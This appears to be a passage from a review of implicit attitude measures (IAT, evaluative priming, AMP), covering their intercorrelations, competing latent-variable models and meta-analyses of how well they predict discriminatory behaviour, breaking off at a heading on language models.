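| IAT and single-target IAT | .62 | .33 | .21 |
| IAT and sorting paired features | .60 | .28 | .22 |
| IAT and AMP | .45 | .27 | .14 |
| IAT and evaluative priming | .41 | .29 | .00 |
| AMP and evaluative priming | .43 | .16 | .06 |

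Across all 21 pairs of measures, the average correlation was .53 for politics, .28 for race and .17 for the self. Each pair correlated most strongly for politics and most weakly for the self. The average for the self is higher than in the study by Bosson and colleagues, probably because several of these tasks closely resemble the IAT. The correlation between the IAT and priming was still .00. With about 300 people, its 95% confidence interval runs from −.11 to .11, so any relationship is very weak.

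Noise accounts for part of the low correlation between the IAT and priming for race. The two tasks had internal consistencies of .86 and .54, so the corrected correlation is .29 / √(.86 × .54), or about .43. For politics, the same correction raises .41 to about .54. If the race tasks had been as reliable as the political ones, we would expect an observed correlation of about .33 instead of .29, which closes roughly a third of the gap between the two topics. For the self, the correlation is zero and stays at zero after correction.

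Correcting with retest correlations instead gives an impossible correlation for race. The retest correlations were .40 for the IAT and .18 for priming, so the corrected value is .29 / √(.40 × .18), or about 1.08. The priming figure is too imprecise to use here because its confidence interval runs from .00 to .36.

The sample also included both Black and White participants, which may have raised the correlation slightly, because the two groups differed by 1.12 standard deviations on the race IAT and 0.57 on priming. Black participants made up only about 8% of the two groups combined, so removing these differences would lower the correlation from .29 to about .26.

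### Why the same two tasks agree on one topic and not another

The IAT correlated with direct measures at .60 on average for politics, .27 for race and .14 for the self. Psychologists often explain the weak correlation for race by people's reluctance to admit to prejudice, and people have less reason to hide their politics. But the indirect measures also correlated with one another most strongly for politics and least for the self. Reluctance to report an attitude is a poor explanation for that, because these tasks don't ask people to report it. Bar-Anan and Nosek found the same pattern among the direct measures. The cause must be something about the topics themselves, or about how people differ on them.

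Bar-Anan and Nosek speculate that some concepts are clearer than others. "Democrats" and "Republicans" mean much the same thing from one task to the next, while the self has many sides and "others" could be anyone. This is only a suggestion, because nobody had defined or measured how clear a concept is.

In *The Implicit Association Test at Age 21* (2019), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack proposed a more testable explanation, that when nearly everyone is on the same side, knowing someone's side doesn't help much in predicting their other scores. IAT scores favoured the self for 90% of participants, White people for 78% and Democrats for 69%. The direction of the IAT score alone explained 38% of the variance in openly stated preferences for politics, 4% for race and 1% for the self. The size of the score explained a further 7% for politics, 6% for race and almost nothing for the self.

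The correlation between the political tasks therefore depends heavily on the presence of two opposed camps. People on opposite political sides differed by 1.49 standard deviations on the IAT and 0.73 on priming. If three quarters of them were Democrats, that difference alone would make the two tasks correlate at about .16, even if scores were uncorrelated within each side. The tasks are supposed to measure which side people prefer, so this difference is part of the attitude of interest, unlike the gap between Black and White participants.

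But an uneven split can't explain most of the difference between topics. People whose IAT favoured Democrats differed from those whose IAT favoured Republicans by 1.38 standard deviations in stated preference, but the corresponding gap for the self was only 0.31. If only the split mattered, the two gaps would be about the same size. By Schimmack's figures, the direction of the self-esteem score correlated at about .09 with stated preference. Splitting people 69 to 31, as in politics, would raise this only to about .14, but the correlation for politics was .64. Schimmack accepts that other factors must play a role.

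People's scores on the self-esteem IAT varied consistently (its internal consistency was .82), but this variation was unrelated to their priming scores. So a lack of variation on the IAT can't be the problem either.

For race, the difference between reacting to a group and reacting to its members may also matter. The IAT correlated more strongly with people's stated preference between the groups (.32) than with their ratings of the individuals in the photographs (.21). Priming and the AMP correlated more strongly with the ratings of individuals (.26 and .41) than with the stated preference (.15 and .35). This pattern fits Olson and Fazio's distinction between categories and individuals, though the differences are modest.

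In politics the distinction should matter less, because people who dislike Republicans will usually dislike George W. Bush too. Each task's two correlations were indeed similar, at .64 and .69 for the IAT and .43 and .46 for priming. This could help explain why the tasks agree better about politics than about race. It doesn't help explain the results for self-esteem, because the priming task there showed words such as "me" and there were no individuals to confuse with the category.

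### Why priming and the AMP did not form a cluster

Evaluative priming and the AMP are the only two of the seven tasks in which people don't have to categorise the pictures of Black and White people or politicians. This difference doesn't seem to be the main reason they agree only weakly with the IAT, because they agreed no better with each other than with the IAT and its relatives. Across topics, priming and the AMP correlated with each other at only .23. The AMP's average correlations with the IAT, brief IAT and go/no-go task were .28 to .30, and priming's were .24 to .29.

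Priming and the AMP are both noisier than the IAT, so correcting for internal consistency gives a fairer comparison. For race, the correlation between priming and the AMP rises from .16 to about .27, still below the corrected values for the IAT with priming (.43) and with the AMP (.36). This is some evidence against the idea that priming and the AMP both measure reactions to individuals. For politics, the corrected correlation between priming and the AMP is about .60, slightly higher than their correlations with the IAT (.54 and .52). The two tasks might form a small cluster for politics, but the differences are too small to rely on.

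The two tasks also differ in important ways. In priming, people judge real words as quickly as they can and try to remember the pictures. In the AMP, they have no deadline, judge a symbol that is meaningless to them and try to ignore the pictures. Bar-Anan and Nosek conclude that both tasks are fairly distinctive and less reliable, and that each might still measure a part of an attitude that no other task measures.

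A small number of people may also account for much of what the AMP measures. When Bar-Anan and Nosek removed the most extreme 10% of scores on the race AMP, its internal consistency fell from .66 to .10 and its average correlation with direct measures fell from .31 to .13. Removing extreme scores weakens any test, but the same step lowered the race IAT's internal consistency only from .86 to .78. Bar-Anan and Nosek had earlier found that the AMP's results depended largely on people who said they had deliberately rated the picture instead of the symbol, and for those people the AMP is closer to a self-report than to an indirect measure.

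The AMP seems to do better with more trials. In a follow-up study with 120 trials instead of 48, it performed about as well as the best of the other tasks. But if a longer test only reduces noise, it should raise the AMP's internal consistency for race from .66 to about .83 and its correlation with the IAT from .27 to only about .30, so length can't explain much of the disagreement between the two measures.

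A different limitation of the IAT is that it seems to measure only people's preference between two groups. Bar-Anan and Nosek calculated a separate score for each group, such as one for Black people and one for White people. IAT scores for one group correlated no more strongly with people's stated feelings about that group than with their stated feelings about the other. On the AMP, the correlation with feelings about the same group was stronger by an average of .09, so AMP scores provide a little information about attitudes toward each group.

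### Two attitudes or one attitude and a method

If people have an implicit attitude to race that is separate from the attitude they report, indirect measures should share something that self-reports lack. The raw correlations support this only weakly. For race, the IAT correlated on average at .36 with the other indirect measures and .27 with direct ones. But priming correlated about equally with the other indirect measures and direct ones (.20 and .19), and the AMP correlated more strongly with direct measures (.31) than with the other indirect ones (.21). Topic also affected both kinds of measure in the same way. Bar-Anan and Nosek say these results do not support the view that direct and indirect measures reflect different things.

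They hesitate to treat this as strong evidence for a single attitude, though. Because the indirect tasks are less reliable than self-reports, noise lowers their correlations with one another more than it lowers their correlations with self-reports. To correct for this, researchers on both sides used latent-variable models, and they reached opposite conclusions.

The two main kinds of model can be written as follows.

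Two attitudes:

- IAT score = loading × implicit attitude + error
- self-report = loading × explicit attitude + error

One attitude:

- IAT score = (loading × attitude) + (loading × IAT method) + error
- self-report = loading × attitude + error

In the first model, the two attitudes may correlate. In the second, all measures depend on the same attitude, and anything else IAT scores have in common comes from the IAT procedure.

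*A Multitrait-Multimethod Validation of the Implicit Association Test* (Nosek and Smyth, 2007) was an early attempt to determine whether implicit and explicit measures reflect one attitude or two. People took an IAT and rated their own attitudes for each of seven pairs, such as flowers and insects or evolution and creation. The researchers divided each IAT into parts to estimate latent variables without random error. A model with separate but correlated implicit and explicit attitudes fitted better than one with a single attitude for each pair.

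*The Implicit Association Test at Age 21* identifies the assumption behind this result. Each topic had only one indirect measure, so the model counted any consistent variation in an IAT as implicit attitude unless it also appeared in the self-ratings or in IATs on other topics. If people's scores on the flower and insect IAT vary consistently for some other reason specific to that test, the model can't distinguish that variation from attitude. The two factors show that the IAT and self-ratings differ, but they could differ in method, attitude or both.

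Schimmack also notes that the average IAT scores for the seven pairs correlated at .86 with the average self-ratings, and argues that a single attitude would easily explain this. But that correlation is across the seven pairs, not across people, so it doesn't show that the two measures rank individuals alike.

### What happens to the estimates when the IATs share a method

In 2018, Bar-Anan and Vianello published a much more thorough test, *A Multi-Method Multi-Trait Test of the Dual-Attitude Perspective*, using the Project Implicit data on race, politics and the self. Their model had an implicit and an explicit attitude for each topic, plus a method factor shared by all the indirect measures across the three topics. They concluded that the evidence favoured separate implicit and explicit attitudes, even for self-esteem.

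In their model, the race tasks had hardly any method variance. The race IAT loaded .62 on the implicit attitude and .11 on the method factor, so the attitude accounted for about 38% of its variance and the method for 1%. The brief IAT's method loading was .02. The method factor therefore contributed .11 × .02, or about .002, to the correlation of .52 between these two very similar tasks.

Schimmack points out in *Open Communication about the invalidity of the race IAT* that this result depends on the assumption that any method variance is shared across topics. Suppose a feature of the sorting procedure affects how someone responds to "Black people" and "White people" on every kind of IAT, but is unrelated to how they respond to "Democrats" and "Republicans". The method factor would not capture this effect, and the model would include it in the implicit attitude to race. To allow for this,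 Schimmack analysed each topic separately and added a factor for whatever the IAT and its variants share on that topic.

For race, adding this factor greatly improved the fit. The chi-square statistic, which is larger when a model fits the data worse, fell from 167 to 112 with only five extra estimates. The share of the race IAT's variance that came from the attitude fell from 43% to 22%.

The table compares the estimates for the three topics. The first two columns give the correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes in models that include both. The third gives the share of IAT variance that comes from the attitude in Schimmack's one-attitude model.

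| Topic | Correlation, Bar-Anan and Vianello | Correlation, Schimmack's two-attitude models | Attitude's share of IAT variance, one-attitude model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | .91 | .89 | 55% |
| Race | .69 | .66 | 22% |
| Self | .29 | .46 | about 12% |

Schimmack later raised the estimate for politics to 64%. The 22% for race is close to Chequer and Quinn's estimate of less than 20% for IATs in general, but the figure varies between studies. When Schimmack fitted a one-attitude model to data from 1,035 people in a study of the 2008 US presidential election, the attitude accounted for 36% of the variance in the race IAT. A sample in which racial attitudes vary more should give a higher figure.

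For politics, both sides agree that the two attitudes are nearly the same. Bar-Anan and Vianello kept them separate because forcing the correlation to equal 1 made the fit worse. But with a sample this large, even a trivial departure from 1 can noticeably worsen the fit, and an IAT method factor could explain the departure equally well.

The self-esteem result casts doubt on both models. The single attitude in Schimmack's model accounted for only 12% of the variance in the Rosenberg scale, the standard questionnaire, and that is hard to believe. Two attitudes don't solve the problem, because the AMP and priming had loadings of only .24 and .13 on the implicit attitude in Bar-Anan and Vianello's model, so that attitude is mostly what the IATs have in common. Schimmack also analysed Falk and colleagues' data, which included ratings by the participants' friends. In those data, the Rosenberg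 scale was one of the best measures of self-esteem, and none of the indirect tasks had a significant loading, so there was no implicit factor.

### Why the fit can't settle the dispute

The two models of racial attitudes look very different, but a little algebra shows how close they are. In Schimmack's version of the two-attitude model without an IAT factor, the race IAT has a loading of .66 on the implicit attitude, which correlates at .66 with the explicit attitude. Any variable that correlates at .66 with another can be divided into a part that it shares with the other variable and a part that it doesn't:

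implicit attitude = (.66 × explicit attitude) + (.75 × remainder)

The .75 is √(1 − .66²), which keeps the total variance at 1. Multiplying both sides by the IAT's loading of .66 gives:

IAT score = (.44 × explicit attitude) + (.50 × remainder) + error

This has the same form as the one-attitude model. The loading of .44 is close to Schimmack's .47 and corresponds to about 19% of the IAT's variance. The remainder accounts for another 25%. Someone who believes in two attitudes treats the remainder as the distinctive part of the implicit attitude, and so counts both parts, 44% of the variance, as valid. Schimmack treats the remainder as method variance and counts only the part shared with self-reports.

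We can't tell from the fit statistics which name is right. The large improvement from adding an IAT factor shows that IAT variants share something that priming and the AMP mostly lack. But a two-attitude model fitted about as well once Schimmack allowed the AMP to depend on the explicit attitude. For race, chi-square was 112 with one attitude and 109 with two. The one-attitude model fitted somewhat better for politics (86 against 99) and slightly worse for self-esteem (32 against 29).

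In the race data, the remainder barely appears in indirect measures with a different procedure. The AMP had no significant loading on the implicit attitude once it could depend on the explicit one, and priming had a low loading. The larger study of racial attitudes by Axt, Connor and colleagues had a similar result. These findings favour Schimmack's interpretation but aren't conclusive, because an IAT could be measuring an automatic reaction to racial categories that the other two tasks seldom provoke.

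The method interpretation also has a problem. If the remainder were a general skill at sorting or switching between tasks, people who had it on one topic should have it on all of them. When Schimmack combined the topics, the IAT method factor for race correlated at .4 with the one for self-esteem and at .2 with the one for politics, but the self-esteem and politics factors correlated at −.3. Schimmack acknowledges that this is inconsistent with a simple method factor.

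A skill might also affect scores in a more complicated way, if people who find it hard to switch between tasks get larger scores in whichever direction they already lean. Most people lean towards White people and the self, so poor switching would usually raise both scores, and the two method factors would correlate. On politics, it would push Democrats' scores up and Republicans' scores down, so the politics factor could be uncorrelated with the other two. This fits the correlation of .4 between race and self-esteem, but not the correlation of −.3 between self-esteem and politics.

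Another possibility is that one of the categories stands out more for some people. This could affect every sorting task on that topic without being a preference. A method effect specific to one topic would be very hard to distinguish from an attitude without using a quite different task.

### Replies from both sides

Vianello and Bar-Anan (2021) welcome the new analysis in their reply, *Can the Implicit Association Test Measure Automatic Judgment?*, but say that it depends on choices about which measures to include and how to build the model. They reached different conclusions with choices they consider better grounded in theory. They also object that researchers need several traits to identify method variance, as in Campbell and Fiske's matrix, and that Schimmack gave up this advantage by examining one topic at a time. They criticise the analysis for omitting some measures and for using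 the Modern Racism Scale to measure political orientation. They accept that the IAT is not yet fully validated, but still consider it the best available candidate for measuring people's automatic judgments.

Schimmack answers that removing the Modern Racism Scale makes no difference and that the race results are almost the same whether the model includes one topic or three. The second point is fair for the original model, since its method factor had almost no effect on the race tasks. But the general objection remains, because with one topic, what the IATs share could be either attitude or method, and only the other measures of that topic can help separate them.

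The two sides also disagree about whether the implicit attitude helps predict anything once the explicit attitude is known. *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (Schimmack, 2021) compares the estimates from both models. The coefficients below show how strongly each attitude predicts self-reported contact with Black people and self-reported voting, with standard errors in parentheses.

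| Outcome and attitude | Vianello and Bar-Anan | Schimmack |
|---|---|---|
| Contact, explicit | −.24 (.05) | −.49 (.16) |
| Contact, implicit | −.12 (.06) | .09 (.18) |
| Intended vote, explicit | .56 (.13) | .88 (.09) |
| Intended vote, implicit | .16 (.14) | −.17 (.10) |
| Past vote, explicit | .10 (.23) | .71 (.10) |
| Past vote, implicit | .66 (.23) | .11 (.11) |

In Vianello and Bar-Anan's model, the explicit political attitude predicts how people intend to vote, while the implicit one predicts how they voted last time. This pattern has no obvious psychological explanation. A more likely cause is that the two attitudes correlate at about .9, which leaves very little information about their separate effects. A correlation that high makes the standard errors about 2.3 times as large as they would be for uncorrelated predictors. The 95% confidence intervals for the effects on past voting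 run from about .21 to 1.11 for the implicit attitude and from −.35 to .55 for the explicit attitude.

The sums of the explicit and implicit coefficients are much more stable than the individual coefficients. For intended votes, the sum is .72 in one model and .71 in the other. For past votes the sums are .76 and .82, and for contact they are −.36 and −.40. The models give fairly similar estimates of how strongly attitudes as a whole predict these reports, but different estimates of how much explicit and implicit attitudes each contribute.

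Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham (2021), in *Can the Implicit Association Test Serve as a Valid Measure*, defend the test differently. They argue that an indirect measure captures automatic thought by observing how people respond under conditions such as a lack of intention or control. The IAT could then be valid even if people can also report the attitude. In their reply, as quoted by Schimmack, they call the one-attitude findings "not at all incompatible" with how many researchers think about implicit evaluation.

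This is close to Fazio and Olson's view that "implicit" should describe the measure and not the attitude. If we accept this view, a high correlation between the latent implicit and explicit attitudes is not a problem. But accepting this view means giving up the stronger claim that implicit attitudes are distinct from what people report. Schimmack cites several statements of that claim by IAT researchers, including Kurdi and colleagues themselves. If the IAT measures the same attitude as a questionnaire, researchers need another reason to prefer it, since questionnaires are quicker and more reliable.

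In part of this exchange, the two sides are discussing different things. Kurdi and colleagues describe the correlations between the IAT and self-reports as high. Schimmack replies that in these data the IAT correlated with self-ratings at only .31 for race and .13 for self-esteem, and that only the .63 for politics counts as high. But those are correlations between single, noisy scores, whereas Schimmack himself argues that the attitudes behind the scores are the same, which means that the attitudes correlate at 1.

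The disagreement about stability is more substantial. Kurdi and colleagues say that attitudes arise from an interaction between the person and the situation, so researchers shouldn't expect an IAT to reveal a fixed characteristic. Schimmack points to a study in which more than 3,000 medical students took a race IAT and a feeling thermometer in their first and fourth years of medical school and their second year of residency. IAT scores correlated at .37 to .40 between occasions, and the correlation was no lower over the full six years than over shorter periods, so something in the scores was evidently very stable.

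The thermometer and the IAT correlated at about .20 on the same occasion and .18 on different ones, so the situation on a given day added almost nothing to their agreement. Thermometer scores from different occasions correlated at .43 to .52. Correcting the .18 with the average retest correlations gives a correlation of about .42 between the lasting parts of the two measures. By this estimate, roughly 39% of the variance in an IAT score lasts for years, but only about 7% is both lasting and shared with the thermometer.

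Schimmack interprets most of the other 32% as method variance specific to the IAT, but an implicit attitude that persisted throughout the students' training would produce the same figures. Like Nosek and Smyth, Schimmack reports results for no indirect measure other than the IAT, so neither interpretation can be tested with a second procedure.

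## Indirect measures compared with behaviour

Researchers can't determine from the statistical models whether the distinctive part of an IAT score is an attitude or a by-product of the sorting procedure. When a questionnaire and an indirect measure give different results for someone's feelings towards Black people, researchers could check which one predicted how that person treats Black people. This may not settle the question, because one person's behaviours towards the same group can be as inconsistent with each other as the measures are.

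### Friendly words and friendly manner

In the 1995 study that introduced the priming measure of racial attitudes, students' priming scores predicted how friendly a Black interviewer found them. Their scores on the Modern Racism Scale did not predict this, but did predict their opinions about the Rodney King verdict, in which a jury acquitted police officers who had beaten a Black motorist.

In *Implicit and Explicit Prejudice and Interracial Interaction*, Dovidio, Kawakami and Gaertner (2002) looked for a similar split within a single conversation. Forty White students had answered a 20-item questionnaire on attitudes towards Black people at the start of the semester. In the laboratory, they did a priming task in which a drawing of a Black or White face appeared for about 23 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. They then decided whether a word such as "kind" or "cruel" could describe a person.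 A high score meant a student responded relatively quickly to negative words after Black faces and to positive words after White ones.

Each student then talked about modern dating for three minutes with a Black partner and three minutes with a White one. The partners worked for the researchers, had practised responding in similar ways, and didn't know the student's scores. Observers rated the friendliness of the student's words and nonverbal behaviour separately. Bias is the student's friendliness towards the White partner minus their friendliness towards the Black partner. The table shows how bias correlated with the two measures.

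| Bias in friendliness | Questionnaire | Priming task |
|---|---|---|
| In the student's words | .40 | .04 |
| In the student's nonverbal behaviour | .02 | .41 |
| According to the student | .33 | .05 |
| According to the partners | −.14 | .40 |

The questionnaire and the priming task correlated at −.09, and bias in words correlated with bias in nonverbal behaviour at only .08. The questionnaire predicted bias only in words, and the priming task only in nonverbal behaviour, so a researcher who studied one kind of behaviour would have concluded that only one of the measures was valid. Dovidio and colleagues explain this by proposing that people monitor their words more closely than their manner, so the attitude they consciously hold guides what they say, while an automatic one affects how they behave as they say it.

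The sample is very small for such a detailed pattern. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of .40 runs from about .10 to .63. For the correlation of .08 between the two kinds of bias, it runs from −.24 to .38, so words and manner could be moderately related. In standard tests, the differences between .40 and .02 (p = .07) and between .41 and .04 (p = .08) both fall just short of significance. Together they are stronger evidence than either alone, because both are in the predicted direction.

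Each student also met only one Black partner and one White partner, so some of what looks like racial bias could be a reaction to those two people. Dovidio and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists have no agreed way to classify behaviours as deliberate or spontaneous. For example, people can control some of their gestures, and they sometimes say things they didn't intend.

### Average correlations across many studies

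A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, can show whether indirect measures generally predict subtle behaviour better than deliberate behaviour. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) combined 46 reports on the IAT in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*. The IAT's average correlation with measures of discrimination was .14, compared with .12 for self-reports. The table gives the averages for five types of outcome.

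| Outcome | IAT | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Openly expressed choices and remarks when dealing with someone | .14 | .19 |
| Judgments about people | .13 | .11 |
| Political preferences | .13 | .16 |
| Nonverbal and subtle verbal behaviour | .07 | .04 |
| Response times on other tasks | .19 | .22 |

The IAT's correlation with nonverbal and subtle verbal behaviour was the lowest of the five, and its confidence interval (−.03 to .18) includes zero. This doesn't support the idea that the IAT is especially good at predicting behaviour that people don't control, though it doesn't directly contradict Dovidio and colleagues, who used a priming task. The IAT's highest correlation was with brain activity (.42), but that estimate comes from a few small studies, and Oswald and colleagues don't count a difference in brain activity as discrimination.

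An earlier meta-analysis by Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009) had found a higher average correlation for the IAT, .24 for racial attitudes and stereotypes. In *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) attribute most of the gap between the two analyses to the choice of correlations. The 2009 analysis included only correlations that theory or the original researchers had given some reason to expect. Oswald and colleagues included any behaviour that could arguably be discrimination, even if the study measured only how people treated White people. The 100 correlations that appear in the same form in both analyses average .26. Another 52, which Oswald and colleagues included but the 2009 rules would have excluded, average .03. Under the 2009 rules, the newer data average .20 for race.

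The broader rule probably understates how well the IAT predicts behaviour, because a preference for White over Black people may have little effect on how someone treats a White person when nobody else is involved. But the narrower rule can overstate it, because researchers can persuade themselves that they expected a result after they have seen it.

In *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (2018), Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues had far more data: 217 reports with 36,071 participants, covering gender, sexuality, age and illness as well as race. The average correlation between indirect measures (mostly IATs) and behaviour was .10. They consider any single average misleading, because they estimate that true correlations mostly range from −.14 to .32 depending on the study. The average was .37 in 13 studies that met all of their criteria for a strong design,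 and .02 in six that did poorly on the criteria. The 13 studies set out to predict behaviour, compared the treatment of two groups, and used tests that closely matched the behaviour.

The figure of .37 probably overstates what a well-designed new study would find. Kurdi and colleagues defined the strict group by features that were associated with higher correlations in the same data, which favours a high average. One of those features was an abstract that presented predicting behaviour as the study's main purpose. As they point out, researchers may have emphasised prediction because the correlation was high. The confidence interval is also wide, from .18 to .54.

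Their data support only half of the pattern that Dovidio and colleagues reported. Self-reports predicted behaviour better when it was more controllable, with an expected correlation of .16 for highly controllable behaviour and .01 for behaviour that people can hardly control. Controllability made no difference to how well indirect measures predicted behaviour.

Individual studies are a poor guide because their samples are small. The median sample was 40 people, the same as in Dovidio and colleagues' study. If the true correlation is .10, a study of that size has only about a one in ten chance of producing a significant result, and any significant positive correlation will be at least .31, about three times the true value. Selective publication could make this worse, though Kurdi and colleagues found no sign of it.

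After Kurdi and colleagues adjusted for measurement error, indirect measures and self-reports each predicted some behaviour that the other did not, with coefficients of .14 and .11. This is some evidence that indirect measures add useful information to self-reports. But only 20% of the studies gave the reliability of their indirect measure, so they had to assume plausible values for the rest. More recently, Olivier Corneille and Bertram Gawronski argued that self-reports are better than implicit measures for assessing psychological characteristics, as Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Self-report measures outperform implicit tools in assessing thoughts and feelings*. In these meta-analyses, indirect measures and self-reports have predicted discrimination about equally badly.

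### Does a correlation of .10 matter?

Both sides accept that the correlations are small, but they disagree about what this implies. Greenwald and colleagues (2015) argue that small effects can do great harm if they affect many people at once or the same person repeatedly. Kurdi and colleagues illustrate this with 5.7 million job openings, each with two equally qualified applicants, a man and a woman. They calculate that a correlation of .10 between implicit gender bias and hiring decisions would give men 3.36 million of the jobs and women 2.34 million.

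This calculation is wrong because the correlation measures how managers with high bias scores differ from managers with low ones, not how much managers favour men overall. Suppose that half of the managers have high scores and hire the man 55% of the time, while the other half have low scores and hire him 45% of the time. The correlation between scores and decisions is .10, yet men and women get the same number of jobs. Replication Index also objects that a correlation doesn't show that whatever the IAT measures causes the behaviour.

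Oswald and colleagues reply in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that all the meta-analyses show that IAT scores predict discrimination poorly. This is clearly correct for judging individuals. With a correlation of .10, someone who used IAT scores to guess which of two people would discriminate more would be right about 53% of the time. Kurdi and colleagues also advise against using a single IAT to decide whom to hire.

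### Agreement with other measures and prediction

Axt, Buttrick and Feng (2023) compared four indirect measures in *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures of Bias and Prejudice*, using data from 120,882 visitors to Project Implicit. The website randomly assigned each visitor to one of ten topics, such as race, age, weight or sexuality, and to one of the four measures. Visitors also reported their attitudes or stereotypes directly and answered questions that served as outcomes, 25 for each topic and 250 in total. These questions covered support for policies, beliefs about the group, contact with its members and expected reactions to meeting them. Every correlation with an outcome came from at least 1,099 people, which avoids the problem of small samples.

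Three of the measures compare two groups. The single-category IAT shows only one group, and Axt and colleagues chose the stigmatised one, such as Black people or old people. The table's third column gives the average correlation, corrected for each measure's internal consistency. The last column shows how many outcomes the measure predicted after accounting for the direct report.

| Measure | Average correlation with outcomes | Corrected for noise in the measure | Outcomes predicted | Predicted beyond the direct report |
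|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-category IAT | .098 | .12 | 76% | 64% |
| IAT | .079 | .09 | 60% | 35% |
| Sorting paired features | .062 | .09 | 50% | 23% |
| Evaluative priming | .028 | .05 | 24% | 8% |

The single-category IAT predicted outcomes best, but its average correlation corresponds to only about 1% of the variation in an outcome. Its results also depended heavily on the topic, with an average correlation of .22 for sexuality and .01 for stereotypes about gender and science.

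Researchers who chose a measure by its agreement with other indirect measures would have picked the ordinary IAT over the single-category IAT. Among visitors who came back and took a second measure on the same topic, the ordinary IAT correlated at .31 with sorting paired features and .15 with priming, while the single-category IAT correlated at only .15 and .00 with those tasks.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose scores on a two-group test depend equally on how negatively people react to Black people and how positively they react to White people, and that the two reactions are unrelated. Two such tests without random error would correlate at 1, but each would correlate at only √.50, or about .71, with an error-free test of reactions to Black people alone. Suppose also that support for some policy depends only on reactions to Black people and correlates at .10 with the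 single-group test. Support would then correlate at only about .07 with the two-group tests, because reactions to White people contribute to the correlation between those tests but are unrelated to support for the policy.

Axt and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, since 78% of their outcomes mentioned only the stigmatised group. Better reliability can't be the reason, because the single-category IAT had lower internal consistency than the ordinary one (.69 against .80 on average). They also rescored the ordinary IAT using only the trials that showed a member of the stigmatised group, and it then predicted 75% of the outcomes instead of 60%. However, the average correlation they give is lower for the rescored test (.062) than for the full test (.079), which is hard to reconcile with the larger share of outcomes it predicted.

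The choice of outcomes clearly helped the single-category IAT. But the two IATs did equally well on the 28 outcomes that mentioned both groups, where a two-group test should have had the advantage. Each improved on the direct report's prediction for eight of them. Axt and colleagues also point out that most questions in prejudice research concern only the stigmatised group.

Kurdi and colleagues had found the reverse, with an average correlation of .10 for the standard IAT and .06 for its variants. However, they combined several variants and compared studies that differed in topic and behaviour. Axt and colleagues' comparison is more trustworthy because they randomly assigned people to measures and used the same outcomes for each. Its main weakness is that every outcome was a self-report, so it can't show which measure best predicts how people act, especially their nonverbal behaviour.

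### Why a single act is hard to predict

An attitude is only one influence on what someone does at a given moment. In a three-minute conversation, a student's friendliness also depends on how tired they are, what their partner has just said and whether they have anything to say about dating. Much of this will change by the next conversation, so one act is an unreliable sample of how the person usually behaves. The observers in Dovidio and colleagues' study agreed fairly well in their ratings of the same conversation, but that doesn't show that the student would act like that again.

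Averaging over many acts, or aggregation, reduces the problem. Suppose that the same kind of act correlates at .20 between two occasions, so that one act has a reliability of .20. The reliability of an average over *k* acts is then:

*k* × .20 / (1 + (*k* − 1) × .20)

If a single act has a reliability of .20, the average of ten acts has a reliability of about .71. Suppose an attitude test has a reliability of .80 and the attitude has a true correlation of .50 with how the person usually behaves. The expected correlation between the test and one act is .50 × √(.80 × .20), or .20. For the same test and attitude, the expected correlation with the average of ten acts is .50 × √(.80 × .71), or about .38.

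Averaging across acts preserves only what they have in common. Averaging nonverbal friendliness over ten conversations would measure it better, but averaging it with verbal friendliness could hide a real difference between the two if they have different causes.

Researchers can also average scores across people. According to Kurdi and colleagues, US regions with higher average race bias on indirect measures also have more lethal use of force by police against African Americans, and such regional correlations tend to be larger than those for individuals. Averaging removes most of the noise in individual scores, but a region's average may reflect local conditions that affect everyone there. A strong correlation between regions doesn't show that the test can identify which individuals discriminate.

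Measures and behaviours also agree better when they are equally specific. The psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen proposed that a measure of what someone intends to do should match the behaviour in action, target, context and time. Oswald and colleagues found that researchers rarely followed this advice. Some used general feelings about a group to predict whether people would judge one defendant guilty, although asking whether members of the group tend to be criminals would have matched the outcome more closely. This may be why self-reports predicted behaviour less well in these studies than in earlier meta-analyses of prejudice and behaviour, where the average correlations were .24 and .26.

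There is less evidence that matching helps indirect measures. Axt and colleagues mention a study in which an IAT about cantaloupes predicted people's liking for cantaloupes better than an IAT about fruit did. In Kurdi and colleagues' data, the expected correlation for indirect measures rose from .05 to .14 as the match improved, but the people who rated the match knew the studies' results. When someone who didn't know the results rated the match, it had no significant effect.

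Matching the question closely to the behaviour also has drawbacks. If researchers ask people whether they would sit next to a Black student tomorrow and then observe where they sit, the answers may correlate highly with the behaviour but reveal little about people's attitudes in other situations. People may also guess the purpose of the study from the question. Researchers face the same choice between general and specific questions when they compare a language model's descriptions of itself with its behaviour.

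### Tasks that work for groups but not for individuals

A laboratory task can also show a clear effect in nearly everyone but rank people poorly, which psychologists call the reliability paradox. If a task slows people down by 50 milliseconds on average, the true effect has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds between people, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 20, almost everyone will show the effect. But the task's reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from true differences between people, is only 10² / (10² + 20²), or 20%. Another task with the same measurement error might have an average effect of only 20 milliseconds but a standard deviation of 30 in the true effects. Its reliability would be 30² / (30² + 20²), or about 69%. An experimenter who wants to demonstrate an effect will choose the first task, although the second is much better for predicting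 how people's behaviour will differ.

Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, argue that poor reliability is a major reason laboratory tasks correlate weakly with questionnaires. Scores can depend on a participant's mood, the noise and lighting in the room, the distance to the screen and the presence of other people. More trials and better statistical models would help, but researchers rarely use them. They also argue that the correlations are weak because the two kinds of measure involve different response processes. If so, even a perfectly reliable task might not agree closely with a questionnaire.

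The paradox doesn't explain why the single-category IAT predicted better than the ordinary one. It would lead us to expect larger average effects from the weaker predictor, and the ordinary IAT did show these on most topics, but its scores were also more internally consistent. The paradox may be more relevant to self-control, where researchers also have many behavioural tasks that tend to disagree. *Do Behavioral Measures of Self-Control Assess Construct-Level Variance?* (2020) reports that most correlations between tasks were small and not significant. It suggests that the tasks may measure unrelated parts of self-control, contain too much error, or maximise differences between conditions within a person rather than differences between people.

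## Language models: self-reports compared with behaviour

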